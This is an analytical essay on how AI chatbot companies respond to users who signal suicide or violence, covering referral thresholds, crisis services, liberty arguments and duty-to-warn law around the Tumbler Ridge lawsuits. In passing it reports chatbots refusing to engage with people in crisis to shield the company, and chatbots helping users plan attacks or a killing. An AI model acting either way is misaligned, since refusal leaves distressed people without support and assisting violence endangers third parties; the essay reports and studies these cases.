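With these weights, a company should show the helpline on very slight evidence but send the police only on much better evidence. It should also call the police about a possible mass attack at a lower probability than about a possible killing of one person. OpenAI's published test, "imminent and credible", doesn't include that second distinction, so a reviewer applying it would treat a threat against Dave the same as a threat against his whole workplace, unless the unpublished criteria separate them.

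In the illustration, the group that reviewers escalated had a predictive value of 0.8%, below the 1.2% needed to justify a police referral for a possible mass attack. On these weights, sending the police to all 12,100 people would do more harm than good. But 0.8% is an average, and some people in the group appear much more dangerous than others. The company should refer those whose individual probability exceeds 1.2%.

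More facts can lift a case over the threshold. The odds that a user who gets this far is a real planner are about 1 to 123. Suppose real planners are ten times as likely as harmless users in this group to mention a newly bought gun. For a user who mentions one, the odds rise to about 1 to 12, a probability of 7.5%. That is enough to justify a police visit over a possible mass attack, but not over a possible killing of one person. Facts from outside the chat, such as the police's record of guns in the Tumbler Ridge attacker's home, can raise the odds in the same way.

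### How far the answer depends on the guesses

Nobody knows the real values of most of these numbers, and small changes to them can reverse the conclusion. The table shows the result of changing one guess at a time, compared with the 1.2% threshold.

| Change to the illustration | Predictive value after review | Above 1.2%? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | No |
| 1 user in a million is planning an attack | 7.5% | Yes |
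| 1 user in 100 million is planning an attack | 0.08% | No |
| Software catches 99% of planners | 0.9% | No |
| Software wrongly flags 0.01% of other users | 7.5% | Yes |
| Software wrongly flags 0.84%, like the judge in the Ash audit | 0.1% | No |
| Reviewers pass on 5% of the false cases | 0.16% | No |

Wrongly flagging fewer harmless people raises the predictive value far more than catching more of the planners does. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was adjusting its classifier's thresholds because the classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. A more sensitive setting would probably lower the predictive value.

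The 1% figure for reviewers may also be optimistic, because reviewers read the same words that misled the software, and a convincing short story is likely to fool both.

The estimates of harm and benefit are just as uncertain. If the harm of a needless police visit is set at 50 instead of 100, the threshold for a mass attack falls to 0.6% and the group in the illustration is above it. But the benefit, *B*, should also allow for the chance that the visit fails. Officers had already been to the Tumbler Ridge attacker's home and taken guns away. If only half of such visits prevent the attack, *B* drops to 4,000 and the threshold doubles to 2.4%. The threshold also doubles if a milder step would have stopped half the attacks, because *B* should then count only the other half.

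This correction matters even more for the helpline message. Suppose the message saves one life for every hundred people who would otherwise have died. The benefit is then 10 instead of 1,000, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to 9%, as high as for a police visit over one death. The message would no longer be justified as a way of preventing deaths, because fewer than 9% of the people who see it would have died that week. The case for it rests on the comfort and practical help it can give to anyone in distress, and the software in the illustration is right more than half the time when judged on whether it identifies people in distress.

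The illustration also covers only mass attacks. Most threats, like Colin's, are against one person, and killings of one person are far more common than mass attacks. The higher base rate makes a referral more likely to be right, but the threshold for referral is also higher because fewer lives are at stake. Reviewers who treated every threat as a possible massacre would apply too low a threshold to Colin.

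These questions can't be answered from OpenAI's count of referrals without knowing the outcomes. If 200 users had been referred in a quarter over possible mass attacks, at least three would have to have been planning one to meet the 1.2% threshold. If each case concerned one possible victim, 19 would have to have been planning an attack to meet the 9% threshold.

Even with a full list of outcomes, it would be hard to tell which referrals were correct. One of the two news reports that OpenAI cited concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. According to Rijo, police accused him of discussing plans over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody before a conditional release, and his lawyer denies his guilt. If he would otherwise have killed his son, the referral prevented the only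 event that could have confirmed the danger.

### Why many attackers are suicidal but few suicidal people attack

Some people who carry out mass attacks want to die. The Violence Project, an American research group, compiled life histories of 172 people who committed mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. About 30% were suicidal before the attack, and another 39% became suicidal during it, for instance because they meant to die at the scene. Among those who attacked their own schools, 92% were suicidal before or during the attack. An FBI study of 63 active shooters found that 48% had shown suicidal thoughts or behaviour beforehand. In the Secret Service's study of school attackers, 78% had.

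These studies were done after the attacks, when investigators had reason to look for signs of despair, so the figures may be somewhat high. They are still well above the rate in the general population, where about one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year.

Suicidal users are unlikely to be attackers, even if most attackers are suicidal. In the illustration, 120 people are planning a mass attack. If 69% of them are suicidal and all of those show signs of it in their chats, that makes 83 people. This is a high estimate, since many attackers become suicidal only at the end. These 83 would be among 1.8 million users who show the same signs, so the chance that any one of those users is planning an attack would be about 1 in 22,000. That is hundreds of times the average for all users, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to justify a police visit.

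Suicidal feelings are stronger evidence of danger to others when the person has also made a threat. Someone who expects to die has less reason to fear arrest and no need to plan an escape. Peter's line that "none of us will be here" is more alarming than a threat against his wife alone would be, because it suggests he has stopped planning for his own life after Friday. Ruth's message shows the same despair but threatens nobody, so it is a reason to contact her sister but almost no evidence that anyone else is in danger.

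## Which reasons for treating the two dangers differently hold up?

Companies treat Ruth and Colin differently in two ways that need justifying. They offer early help mainly to people who may hurt themselves, and OpenAI involves the police only for threats to others. An argument that supports one difference may not support the other, and some arguments explain the companies' behaviour without justifying it. Privacy, OpenAI's stated reason, applies to both users, so the justification has to rest on something else.

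### Is there any help to offer Colin?

A chatbot can give Ruth a helpline number because someone will answer when she calls. ThroughLine, which supplies the listings in Claude's helpline banner, also works with ChatGPT and Gemini and draws on 1,600 helplines, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). Adding a number to a reply costs a company almost nothing.

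Colin has far fewer places to get help. The National Violence Prevention Hotline, an American charity, "proposes to provide" confidential support to people who feel driven to violence. *National Violence Prevention Hotline needs your attention* (2022), a supporter's post on the community site Daily Kos, reports that in November 2022, five years after its founding, the hotline had still not opened because it lacked money. Its founder, Paul Krauss, said that people on the verge of violence emailed almost every week to ask whether it was open. He was seeking funds at the time, but if he is right, some people in Colin's position want help and can't find it.

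ThroughLine is developing a service for users who show signs of violent extremism, which would combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to human services. As of April, the service had no release date, and the company had not decided whether it would ever alert the authorities. The service might not suit Colin, because his quarrel is with a colleague.

People who are violent towards a partner have more options. *Identifying, assessing and responding to perpetration of domestic abuse* describes Britain's Respect Phoneline, which advises callers who worry about their own behaviour and directs them to local programmes. A domestic violence shelter in Baltimore runs a similar 24-hour line, Gateway to Change. Its staff ask what led to the violence and help the caller plan how to walk away next time. Critics warned that people would die because of the line. Advocates worried that someone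 might ring in the middle of an attack, but according to Truthout's *A New Domestic Violence Hotline Aims to Stop People From Doing Harm*, that has not happened there or on the Massachusetts line it copied. Gateway to Change took 44 calls between April and December 2025 without advertising. Peter could use such a line tonight, but Colin couldn't, because Dave is not his partner.

Nobody has shown that these phone lines prevent violence. The evidence on longer programmes for violent partners is mixed, according to *The Impact of Trauma and Substance Use on Emotion Regulation*. In one review, three of four randomised trials found less violence afterwards. Another review found fewer police reports but no clear reduction in violence reported by victims, which could mean that some men had only become better at avoiding the police. *Child Maltreatment and Intimate Partner Violence in Mental Health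 Settings* notes that there is also very little research on how to respond safely to someone who admits to violence in a relationship.

But the evidence for showing Ruth a crisis line number is also weaker than it looks. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. They cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which putting the patient directly in touch with the next service worked much better than an electronic referral. Even for safety plans, which researchers have linked to less suicidal behaviour, there is little evidence of an effect on deaths, according to Ghosh, Tack and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*. Companies show Ruth the number anyway because it is easy to do and may help. That would also be a good enough reason to offer Colin something that takes little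 effort to provide.

Offering Colin help is feasible. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes tests in which researchers posed as would-be attackers. Claude discouraged them in 76% of its responses and often added crisis resources when it refused. Some general mental health lines also prepare for callers who may be a danger to others. The *Threat Assessment Job Aid* (2023), written for the helpline of NAMI, an American mental health charity, gives staff questions for judging whether a caller is at high risk of seriously hurting someone.

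So the shortage of services explains why companies offer Colin so little. For now, it also justifies offering him something different from what Ruth gets, but not offering him nothing. The companies could also help reduce the shortage. Three of them already use ThroughLine, and the Baltimore shelter started its line by adding a phone number and staff training to an existing call centre.

### What can go wrong when police come for Ruth

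Suicide is not a crime in most countries, so police officers' weapons and powers of arrest would do little to help Ruth. To Saltz and Leibowicz's knowledge, no AI company was sending self-harm cases to the police in early 2026. Two claims could justify that restraint: that police sometimes hurt the people they come to check on, and that fear of such visits makes suicidal people hide what they feel.

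*Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* (Ward, Fix and colleagues, 2025) covers 10,615 people whom American police shot between 2015 and 2020. There were signs of mental illness or substance use in 2,454 cases. About two-thirds of those people died, compared with about half of the others. The police had come because of a suicidal or behavioural health crisis in 563 of these cases, and for a wellbeing check in another 91. Ward and colleagues could identify a clinician or other non-police responder at the scene in only 21 of the 2,454.

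These figures don't measure the risk of a single visit, because the study covered only encounters that ended in a shooting, and most welfare checks presumably don't. News and police accounts described 81% of the people shot as violent or threatening towards others, although that includes charging at the officers after they arrived. One in ten showed only suicidal or self-harming behaviour.

Some people face more risk from police than others. MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* (2025) examined police use of force on mental health calls in 13 large American cities with data on race. Black people were overrepresented in 12 of them. A reviewer at OpenAI who asks for a welfare check may not know the user's race or how the local police behave.

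The evidence that people hide suicidal thoughts is stronger. Roughly half of those who have such thoughts deny them when a health professional or researcher asks, according to an analysis described in Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021). *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018) asked 66 therapy clients why they had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being forced to stay in hospital. Some thought that even mild suicidal thoughts would lead to this. Richards and colleagues interviewed patients who had attempted suicide after reporting no thoughts of self-harm, and heard similar fears about stigma and losing control. Many of these patients wanted doctors to listen without overreacting, and Psychiatric News (2018) reports that just mentioning hospital could damage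 their trust.

People in crisis also fear the police. In *Trustworthy Crisis Mental Health Care*, a mother who sought help for her daughter describes following an officer's advice that the daughter should go to jail instead of a psychiatric service. The daughter spent nine days in jail without anyone assessing her. People who had been suicidal told Saltz and Leibowicz that some avoid helplines because a call might end in an involuntary hold. These are personal accounts, so they don't show how many people stay silent.

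Forced treatment can also increase the risk of the deaths it is meant to prevent. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) examined patients in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom some emergency doctors would have hospitalised and others would have released. Chance largely determined which doctor a patient saw, so the effect of hospitalisation could be estimated. For these patients, a forced stay raised the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. Their earnings also fell and more of them used homeless shelters, which may partly explain the increase in deaths. The findings are preliminary and don't apply to patients whom nearly every doctor would hospitalise.

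The same objections could be made to sending police to Colin, but a visit to him can also protect someone else. Officers can provoke an angry man, and Krauss says that most people who are thinking of killing someone won't tell their therapist. In the Allegheny study, hospitalisation also raised the chance of a violent-crime charge, by 2.6 percentage points from a base of 3.3%. But even if the visit does Colin no good, police can help Dave by warning him, finding out whether Colin has a gun and, where the law allows, taking it away. When police visit Ruth, any harm falls on the person they came to help.

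This is a sound reason to treat police as a last resort for self-harm, but a weaker reason to rule them out, because a responder who reaches someone during an attempt may save their life. Visits can also go well. In one area of England or Wales, mental health staff and police answer crisis calls together, and most of the young people interviewed for *Organising, sustaining, experiencing and integrating mental health crisis care* found these teams calming and non-judgemental. One valued the health workers because they were more used to people in crisis than the police were. A company can ask for a team like this where one exists, but elsewhere a call to the emergency services may bring the police regardless of what the company intended.

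### Protecting people from others and from themselves

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". If a police visit is coercive, Mill's principle allows a company to send officers to protect Dave from Colin but not to protect Ruth from herself. OpenAI gave privacy, not liberty, as its reason, so the principle works better as a justification for its rule on the police than as an explanation of why it adopted the rule.

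Mill's best-known example makes the case for leaving Ruth alone less clear. Mill wrote that we may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the danger, we should only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think properly. A suicidal crisis can resemble that kind of agitation. Saltz and Leibowicz observe that people can move towards a crisis and back to stability, sometimes within one conversation, so Ruth may not want to die on Tuesday even though she wrote the letters tonight.

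A defender of liberty can accept this and still object to most police visits. The exception would allow a short intervention to find out whether Ruth means it, but would hardly justify detaining her for days because of one message. So the principle still supports a presumption against coercing suicidal adults, though very strong evidence could overcome it. It protects a sixteen-year-old much less, since Mill excluded children from it.

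Nothing in Mill supports being slow to act on violence. He had no objection to reasoning or pleading with people, even about their own affairs, and a chatbot does no more than that when it asks Colin what happened with Dave. He also thought that anyone who saw a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime" could step in before it happened. He warned that governments abuse the power to prevent crimes more easily than the power to punish them, but he did not require the crime to be imminent. If Colin had bought a gun for an attack next spring, he would meet Mill's test but might not meet OpenAI's.

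Geist makes a related argument about chatbots in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. If companies report users on weak evidence, he writes, people could face police investigations over what they wrote in private, and the same standard would presumably apply to their emails and text messages. He thinks companies should publish their standards before governments consider lowering them. This is a good argument against a low threshold for reporting users to the police, but it doesn't apply to offering Colin a counsellor.

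### Most violent talk is harmless

People write murder mysteries, research massacres and say they will kill a brother when they are only joking or annoyed. Cheon and colleagues warn that if companies read fiction, jokes and venting as threats, people who have done nothing may face investigation. They offer no data on how often that happens, but the school teams settled about 70% of threats as passing remarks, which suggests it could happen often.

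This both explains and justifies a high threshold for police referral. It supports a high threshold for the other steps only if a mistake there would also do serious harm, and for most of them it wouldn't. NAMI's list of warning signs for violence includes "I am furious with my boss". Calling the police over that sentence would be absurd, but it gives a helpline worker good reason to ask another question, and a chatbot could do the same.

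Companies already accept this reasoning for self-harm. Anthropic's helpline banner, for instance, appears even for fiction about suicide.

A fair reply is that a novelist whom a chatbot asks about hurting people may feel accused, while one who sees a suicide helpline may feel that the software has misread the chapter. Users who feel accused may leave. Reuters cites a 2025 study from New York University which found that sympathisers of militant groups moved to less regulated services such as Telegram when platforms tightened their moderation. But careful wording can make a question feel much less accusatory. If the chatbot says, "That sounds like a rotten week. What's going on with Dave?", the user may answer that Dave is a character in a play.

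Human review and account restriction require better evidence than asking the user a question does, because a wrongful ban can make someone lose months of work. They require much less evidence than a referral that could end in an arrest.

### Does fear of reporting silence people?

If users think a company may report them, some will stop writing about the thoughts that trouble them most. They lose whatever help the chatbot could have given, and the company loses the chance to notice the danger. Most of the evidence comes from studies, summarised by Cheon and colleagues, of government surveillance after Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013. Penney found that views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell. Marthews and Tucker found fewer searches for terms that people thought might attract the government's attention. In a later survey by Penney, most respondents said government monitoring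 would make them more careful about what they searched for.

Two of these studies measured what people read or looked up, and the third what they expected to do. None measured whether a suicidal or violent person stopped confiding in anyone. All three also concerned surveillance by a government, and readers lost little by avoiding an article on terrorism. Someone who has nobody else to talk to may keep typing whatever the company's policy is. Cheon and colleagues call the evidence analogical and list the effect of referral policies on help-seeking among questions future surveys could examine.

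Evidence from phone lines is more relevant, though it comes only from the people who run them. JAC Patrissi, who founded the Massachusetts line for abusive partners, told Truthout that callers tell "a whole truth" when the police aren't involved. Some said they had never told anyone before, because even a therapist's notes can end up in court. If that is typical, fear of being reported keeps people like Colin from talking, as well as people like Ruth, and Edwards's finding that homicides rose where therapists had to give warnings would fit.

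The argument therefore supports a high, published threshold for reporting anyone, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI should report Colin and not Ruth. Justifying that difference requires a separate premise, that Dave's life is at stake.

Contact alerts could silence people too. Some of the suicidal young adults in Ghosh and colleagues' focus groups had become reluctant to ask for help again after someone revealed their suicidal thoughts without their consent. Others didn't want to burden their families, or feared that relatives would start watching them for warning signs. Ruth chose her sister as her contact and can remove her, but a teenager whose parents have linked the accounts has less say. Meta's low bar for alerting parents may therefore do harm that nobody has measured.

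### Laws and lawsuits

Companies also have a legal reason to put self-harm first. Every state law on companion chatbots requires a protocol for it, and few require one for violence. Families have also sued over suicides, so a company's lawyers would want a helpline message on record.

These legal duties explain much of what companies do, and they justify having a self-harm protocol. They don't justify the lack of one for violence, because nothing in the laws stops a company from offering Colin help too. A company could reply that it has limited staff and must meet its legal duties first, but that argument is less persuasive than it was when the products were new, because OpenAI now has enough staff to make 200 police referrals in a quarter.

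Fear of liability can also make the response to suicidal users worse. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that chatbots miss a chance to help people in crisis when they refuse to engage in order to protect the company. Several of its authors worked for Microsoft and two for a company that trains people in suicide prevention, so they know the problem first-hand but also have a stake in the remedy. ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, also told Reuters that if the chatbot shuts down the conversation, "no one knows that happened", and the person may still have no support.

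The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits now create the opposite pressure on violence, because a company that fears being blamed for the next attack has a reason to report more people on weaker evidence. Emanuel and colleagues cite research showing that fear of liability can similarly lead doctors to overtreat, and suggest that this may be happening in psychiatric emergencies. If courts move the threshold for Colin, it may end up at the level that best protects the company, even if a different level would protect Dave better.

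### Dave has not agreed to the risk

The reasons so far concern the user, but Dave has the most to lose from Colin's message and doesn't know it exists. Ruth can ring the helpline or her sister, but Dave can't stay at home on Monday or ask his employer for protection, because nobody has warned him. He hasn't accepted OpenAI's terms of service or weighed privacy against safety. On this view, companies should take the early steps sooner for Dave than for Ruth, who can still seek help herself, but they do the opposite.

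Colin may be innocent too. He didn't agree to a police visit over a bad joke, and Dave's ignorance of the threat doesn't make it any more likely to be real. The standard of evidence for a police referral should therefore stay high. But a supportive reply or a temporary limit on what ChatGPT will help with would inconvenience Colin very little and might protect Dave. Dave's claim to protection is thus a strong argument for acting early and mildly on threats, which is where companies have done least.

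Another weakness is that the sorting itself can fail, as it does with Peter's message. Ward and colleagues studied people shot by police. Of the 2,454 whose cases involved mental illness or substance use, 823 (about a third) had shown both self-harming behaviour and violence towards others. The share among ChatGPT's users is surely much lower, because people shot by police are an unusual group and some of the violence was against the officers. Still, NAMI warns its helpline staff that growing hopelessness can make people more likely to act on violent urges.

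Charvonne Holliday Nworu, a public health researcher who helped create the Baltimore hotline, was five when her father killed her mother and then himself. If reviewers labeled such a man "suicidal", a rule that kept the police out of suicidal cases would protect his privacy but leave people like her mother in danger. OpenAI's rule avoids this only if the reviewer keeps checking for danger to other people after finding the first sign of self-harm.

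### Which differences survive

| Step | What the arguments support |
|---|---|
| Supportive reply | Different help for each danger, offered equally early |
| Human review | No difference, since reading a private chat intrudes on Ruth and Colin alike |
| Account restriction | A difference: limits can deny Colin help with an attack but would mostly isolate Ruth |
| Contact alert | More caution with threats, because the contact may be the target |
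| Emergency services | A difference in who should go: clinicians for Ruth where possible, police if Colin may be armed |
| Police referral | A difference: available for serious threats to others, and a last resort for self-harm |

Contact alerts are the least settled of these. Colin might want to name a brother for OpenAI to call if Colin started talking about hurting someone. The brother could visit and take the car keys, and Colin would have agreed to the call in advance, as Ruth did. But the brother might also take Colin's side against Dave, or tell Colin to delete the chat. Peter's obvious contact is the wife he is threatening. Those dangers justify vetting the contact before each alert about violence, but they don't justify the current policy, which lets an adult ask OpenAI to call someone about suicide but not about violence.

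The difference over calling the police is the easiest to justify, but not as an absolute rule. Suppose Ruth writes that she has already swallowed the pills, stops replying, and has never named a contact. The arguments about coercion and distrust still apply, but she may die within hours and no milder step can reach her. If the company knows her address and only the police can get there in time, respect for her privacy is a good reason for restraint but doesn't justify refusing to call them.

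## Should AI companies be legally required to warn?

A company may have good reason to warn Dave about Colin, or to send an ambulance to Ruth, without having a legal duty to do either. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, thinks the lack of a legal duty is a mistake. It points out that banks must report suspicious transactions and health professionals must report dangerous patients, and argues that no institution should set its own reporting standards when public safety is at risk. The comparison with health professionals is weaker than it sounds, because Canada's leading case, *Smith v. Jones*, allowed a psychiatrist to disclose a danger but did not order him to.

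A legislature could create a duty to warn, or courts could recognise one under negligence law, as the families suing over Tumbler Ridge want them to.

### The case for a narrow duty

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm by that failure. When a third person killed the victim, the duty of care is usually the hardest of these to show.

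Lior wants courts to recognise a duty that depends on what a company already knows. The duty would cover conversations that automated systems have flagged as dangerous, and courts would set its limits case by case. Tumbler Ridge is "relatively straightforward" on this view, because software flagged the messages and people read them. A company could sometimes meet the duty by restricting an account or alerting an emergency contact, and would call the police only in extreme cases.

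Lior's proposal would also spare courts a difficult technical argument. Many lawsuits claim that a chatbot is a defective product, which is hard to prove when nobody can fully explain why a model gave a particular answer. Under the proposal, a court would instead ask what people at the company knew and what they did about it.

Lior suggests that the duty might extend to self-harm. A suicidal user often has nobody comparable to Tatiana Tarasoff's family whom a company could warn, so Lior proposes that even adults could name an emergency contact. OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact the following month. If its reviewers found a serious concern in Ruth's chat and nobody notified her sister, a court could easily identify what the company should have done. But in *Bellah*, a California court refused to require a psychiatrist to warn a suicidal patient's parents. A judge who required OpenAI to tell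 Ruth's sister would be imposing a duty on a chatbot company that the *Bellah* court refused to impose on a psychiatrist, unless the judge relied on OpenAI's promise to notify her.

A duty to warn that covered self-harm would also increase companies' fear of liability, which can make their chatbots back away from people in crisis. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* notes that nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek professional help, and that some use chatbots instead.

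### Does a company have a special relationship with its users?

Lior's argument relies heavily on what a company knows, but the duty in *Tarasoff* came from the therapists' relationship with their patient, not from knowledge alone.

A chatbot company might have a similar relationship with some users. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), wonders whether a therapist's duty would be appropriate "to the extent that someone is substituting chat for a therapist". The argument is easier to make about an app sold as therapy. *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, a Volokh Conspiracy post by the law professor Eugene Volokh, discusses an article that would apply the *Tarasoff* duty to such apps. Volokh finds this legally plausible because judges created the duty in many states and could extend it.

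But if the duty to warn depends on how someone uses a chatbot, so does Dave's protection. For the same threat, he would have a claim if Colin had spent months discussing his panic attacks with ChatGPT, but perhaps not if Colin had used it to write a complaint about his shift.

Courts also look at how much control the defendant had over the dangerous person. A therapist can see a patient again or seek a hospital hold. OpenAI can close Colin's account, which stops him using ChatGPT but has little effect on what he does at work on Monday. The Tyee's *Tumbler Ridge Tragedy AI Regulation Failure* (2026), by a health ethics researcher, argues that OpenAI made "a clinical-style risk assessment it was never equipped to make". Being unequipped for such assessments is a good reason to want outside rules, but it also weakens the analogy with a therapist, whose duty assumes professional skill.

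Volokh's post points to another basis for a duty that doesn't require a special relationship. Tort law already requires people to take reasonable care when their actions may help someone else cause harm, such as when they lend a car to a bad driver. Chatbots can also provide this kind of help. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* describes a March 2026 test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which researchers asked ten chatbots to help plan attacks. Across 720 responses, the chatbots assisted 80% of the time on average. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI typically refused.

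If ChatGPT helped Colin work out when Dave would be alone, OpenAI would have contributed to the danger. Reasonable care might at first have required only that the chatbot refuse. But once it has helped, refusing later doesn't take the information back, and tort law can require someone who has created a risk to try to stop the harm. This may be the stronger argument for the Tumbler Ridge families, since they allege both that ChatGPT assisted the attacker and that OpenAI kept quiet about her.

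Volokh is sceptical of *Tarasoff* itself and worries about how far the reasoning would extend. Volokh asks whether a carmaker, which also contributes to the harm when a drunk person drives one of its cars, should report erratic driving to the police, and whether Alexa should report a suspicious question. If people want a right not to have their own belongings report them, Volokh argues, legislatures or courts may have to stop ordinary tort law from eroding it. Lior's version avoids the worst of this by starting from conversations that a company has already flagged, but a court that relied on the chatbot's contribution to the harm would have no obvious reason to limit the duty to those conversations.

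### Whom would the company have to protect?

Colin named Dave, and his other chats may show where they both work, so OpenAI could probably identify the person in danger. But Lior notes that many violent conversations have no identifiable target, and states already differ on whether a therapist's duty covers such cases.

California's rule requires an identifiable victim. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him. Under California's rule, a chatbot company could owe a duty to the husband, who is clearly identifiable, but not to the people in a shopping mall. That would be odd, because a possible mass attack puts more lives at stake and so justifies a police referral on weaker evidence than a threat to one person.

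Requiring an identifiable victim makes more sense for a duty to warn than for a duty to protect. A company can't usefully warn everyone who might visit a mall, but the police can speak to the person who threatened it. A court could therefore require an identifiable victim before a company has to warn anyone directly, but only an identifiable place or group before the company has to call the police. *Smith v. Jones* already allows disclosure to protect a group.

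### The incentive not to look

If a company is liable only for dangers its staff have read about, it can reduce its liability by having them review fewer conversations. OpenAI, for example, could let software end Colin's chat without sending it to a reviewer. Lior recognises that a broad duty could have this effect but expects courts to reject "willful blindness", given the evidence that chatbot conversations can precede serious harm.

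The doctrine of wilful blindness would apply to only some companies. In American law, it generally means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one already strongly suspects. A manager who tells reviewers not to open a flag marked "threat to kill" might qualify. A company that never built the detector would not, because it knows that some of its users are probably dangerous but has no suspicion about Colin in particular.

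Some companies may soon be unable to read their users' conversations. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes a WhatsApp mode, launched in May 2026, in which Meta cannot read a user's conversation with Meta AI because the processing takes place inside hardware designed to shut the company out. This protects users from police demands, lawsuits and data breaches, but it also prevents reviewers from finding out about a threat to Dave. Christakis treats such designs as a real advance in privacy and acknowledges that they reopen the old argument over encryption. A duty to warn would give companies another reason to adopt them, regardless of what their users want.

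A court could instead hold companies responsible for dangers they *should* have known about, as *Tarasoff* did with therapists. A company would then gain nothing by not looking for them, but it would have to scan everyone's conversations to avoid liability. Lior's narrow version avoids requiring this surveillance but, like any duty based on actual knowledge, gives companies some reason not to look. It is the better choice while most companies monitor chats for their own reasons, but it would work badly if they stopped.

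### The incentive to report too much

Diab argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that a legal duty to report would push companies to protect themselves by reporting ambiguous messages. A company may have only "fragments of language", so the police would have to find the missing facts for every report.

The threshold formula from the earlier illustration shows how strong the pressure could be. Suppose a company expects to pay $10 million if it fails to report someone who then carries out an attack, and a needless report costs it $1,000 in staff time and lost goodwill. Reporting saves the company money whenever the probability of an attack exceeds

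1,000 / (10,000,000 + 1,000) ≈ 0.01%

That is one in 10,000, less than a hundredth of the 1.2% at which a police visit over a possible mass attack did more good than harm. The company would report all 12,100 people whom reviewers escalated in the illustration, and would come close to reporting all 1.2 million whom the software flagged, without human review. The dollar figures are guesses, but the imbalance would remain even if they changed a lot, because the company pays for a missed case while the user bears most of the harm from a false alarm.

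A legislature could reduce the imbalance by making companies liable for careless reports too, or by limiting liability to cases that a trained reviewer had judged serious. Without some measure like these, Diab's prediction will probably come true.

The same argument is less convincing when critics apply it to Canada's Bill C-34. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an article by an official of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, warns that heavy penalties will lead companies to send "false positives" to the police. The penalties do give companies a reason to interrupt too many conversations. But the bill would have the chatbot direct the user to a crisis service without passing the chat to anyone, and it sets no penalty simply for deciding not to call the RCMP. Companies might still report more people because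 the bill is vague or because they fear bad publicity, but these are weaker incentives than a fine.

### When does a company become an arm of the state?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, so it doesn't normally apply when a private company reads its users' messages. If OpenAI chooses to read Colin's chats and send them to the police, a court will probably let prosecutors use them. That changes if the government made the company search the chats.

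Government encouragement can be enough to make a private company's search count as a government search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches, including some that federal rules permitted but did not require. The government had removed legal barriers to the tests and made plain that it wanted the results. The court upheld the tests as reasonable, but a search of millions of private conversations would be harder to defend.

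A law on violent threats could follow the law on child abuse material, which requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it. Appeal courts have generally held that companies that scan under that law are acting for themselves rather than for the government. If a law on threats required scanning, a judge might exclude Colin's messages from his trial, along with any evidence the police found by following them up, which could make it harder to convict him.

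Police may search without a warrant in an emergency, so this problem is smallest when an attack is close. People demand earlier reporting because of threats that are months away, such as the one at Tumbler Ridge, and the problem is greatest for those threats.

An expert body between companies and the police would raise the issue again. Van Dort favours expert screening, and Diab compares such a body to the Canadian agency that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), an American appeal court held that the national child abuse tip line was a government body or its agent, and that it had carried out a search by opening email attachments that the company had not examined. A panel on violent threats might therefore need a warrant to read any message that a company's staff had not already read.

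The Charter of Rights and Freedoms raises similar concerns in Canada. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist writes that a 2021 government proposal for monitoring and rapid reporting drew wide criticism for "deputizing platforms as agents of law enforcement". The government's next bill expressly exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for most harmful content. The Justice Centre adds that voluntary reports could give police conversations they would otherwise need a judge's approval to obtain. If C-34 in practice compels companies to detect threats, a defendant could argue that the state caused the search, even though the company itself decided to call the RCMP.

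### What the courts must decide

No court is known to have ruled on whether an AI company has a duty to warn. The December order in the Tumbler Ridge litigation concerned the secrecy of the attacker's chats. OpenAI has been trying to get those cases dismissed since September, when it filed dozens of motions, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026).

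A judge considering such a motion assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. On the duty to warn, Judge Corley may first have to choose between Californian and Canadian law. If she applies Californian law, she must decide whether OpenAI's relationship with the attacker, or the help ChatGPT allegedly gave, created a duty to protect other people. She must then consider whether policy concerns, such as the burden on companies and the effect on users' privacy, should limit that duty. She must also address OpenAI's free-speech defence.

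Even if the claim survives, the families would have to show that the June 2025 decision was unreasonable given what reviewers had read, and that a call would probably have prevented the attack. The second point may be harder to prove, since police and doctors had already intervened without preventing the attack.

A ruling for OpenAI could have narrow or broad effects, depending on the judge's reasoning. If she decides that no victim was identifiable, someone like the North Carolina husband could still sue. If she decides that chatbot companies have no special relationship with their users, a claim like his also becomes weaker, except where the chatbot itself helped.

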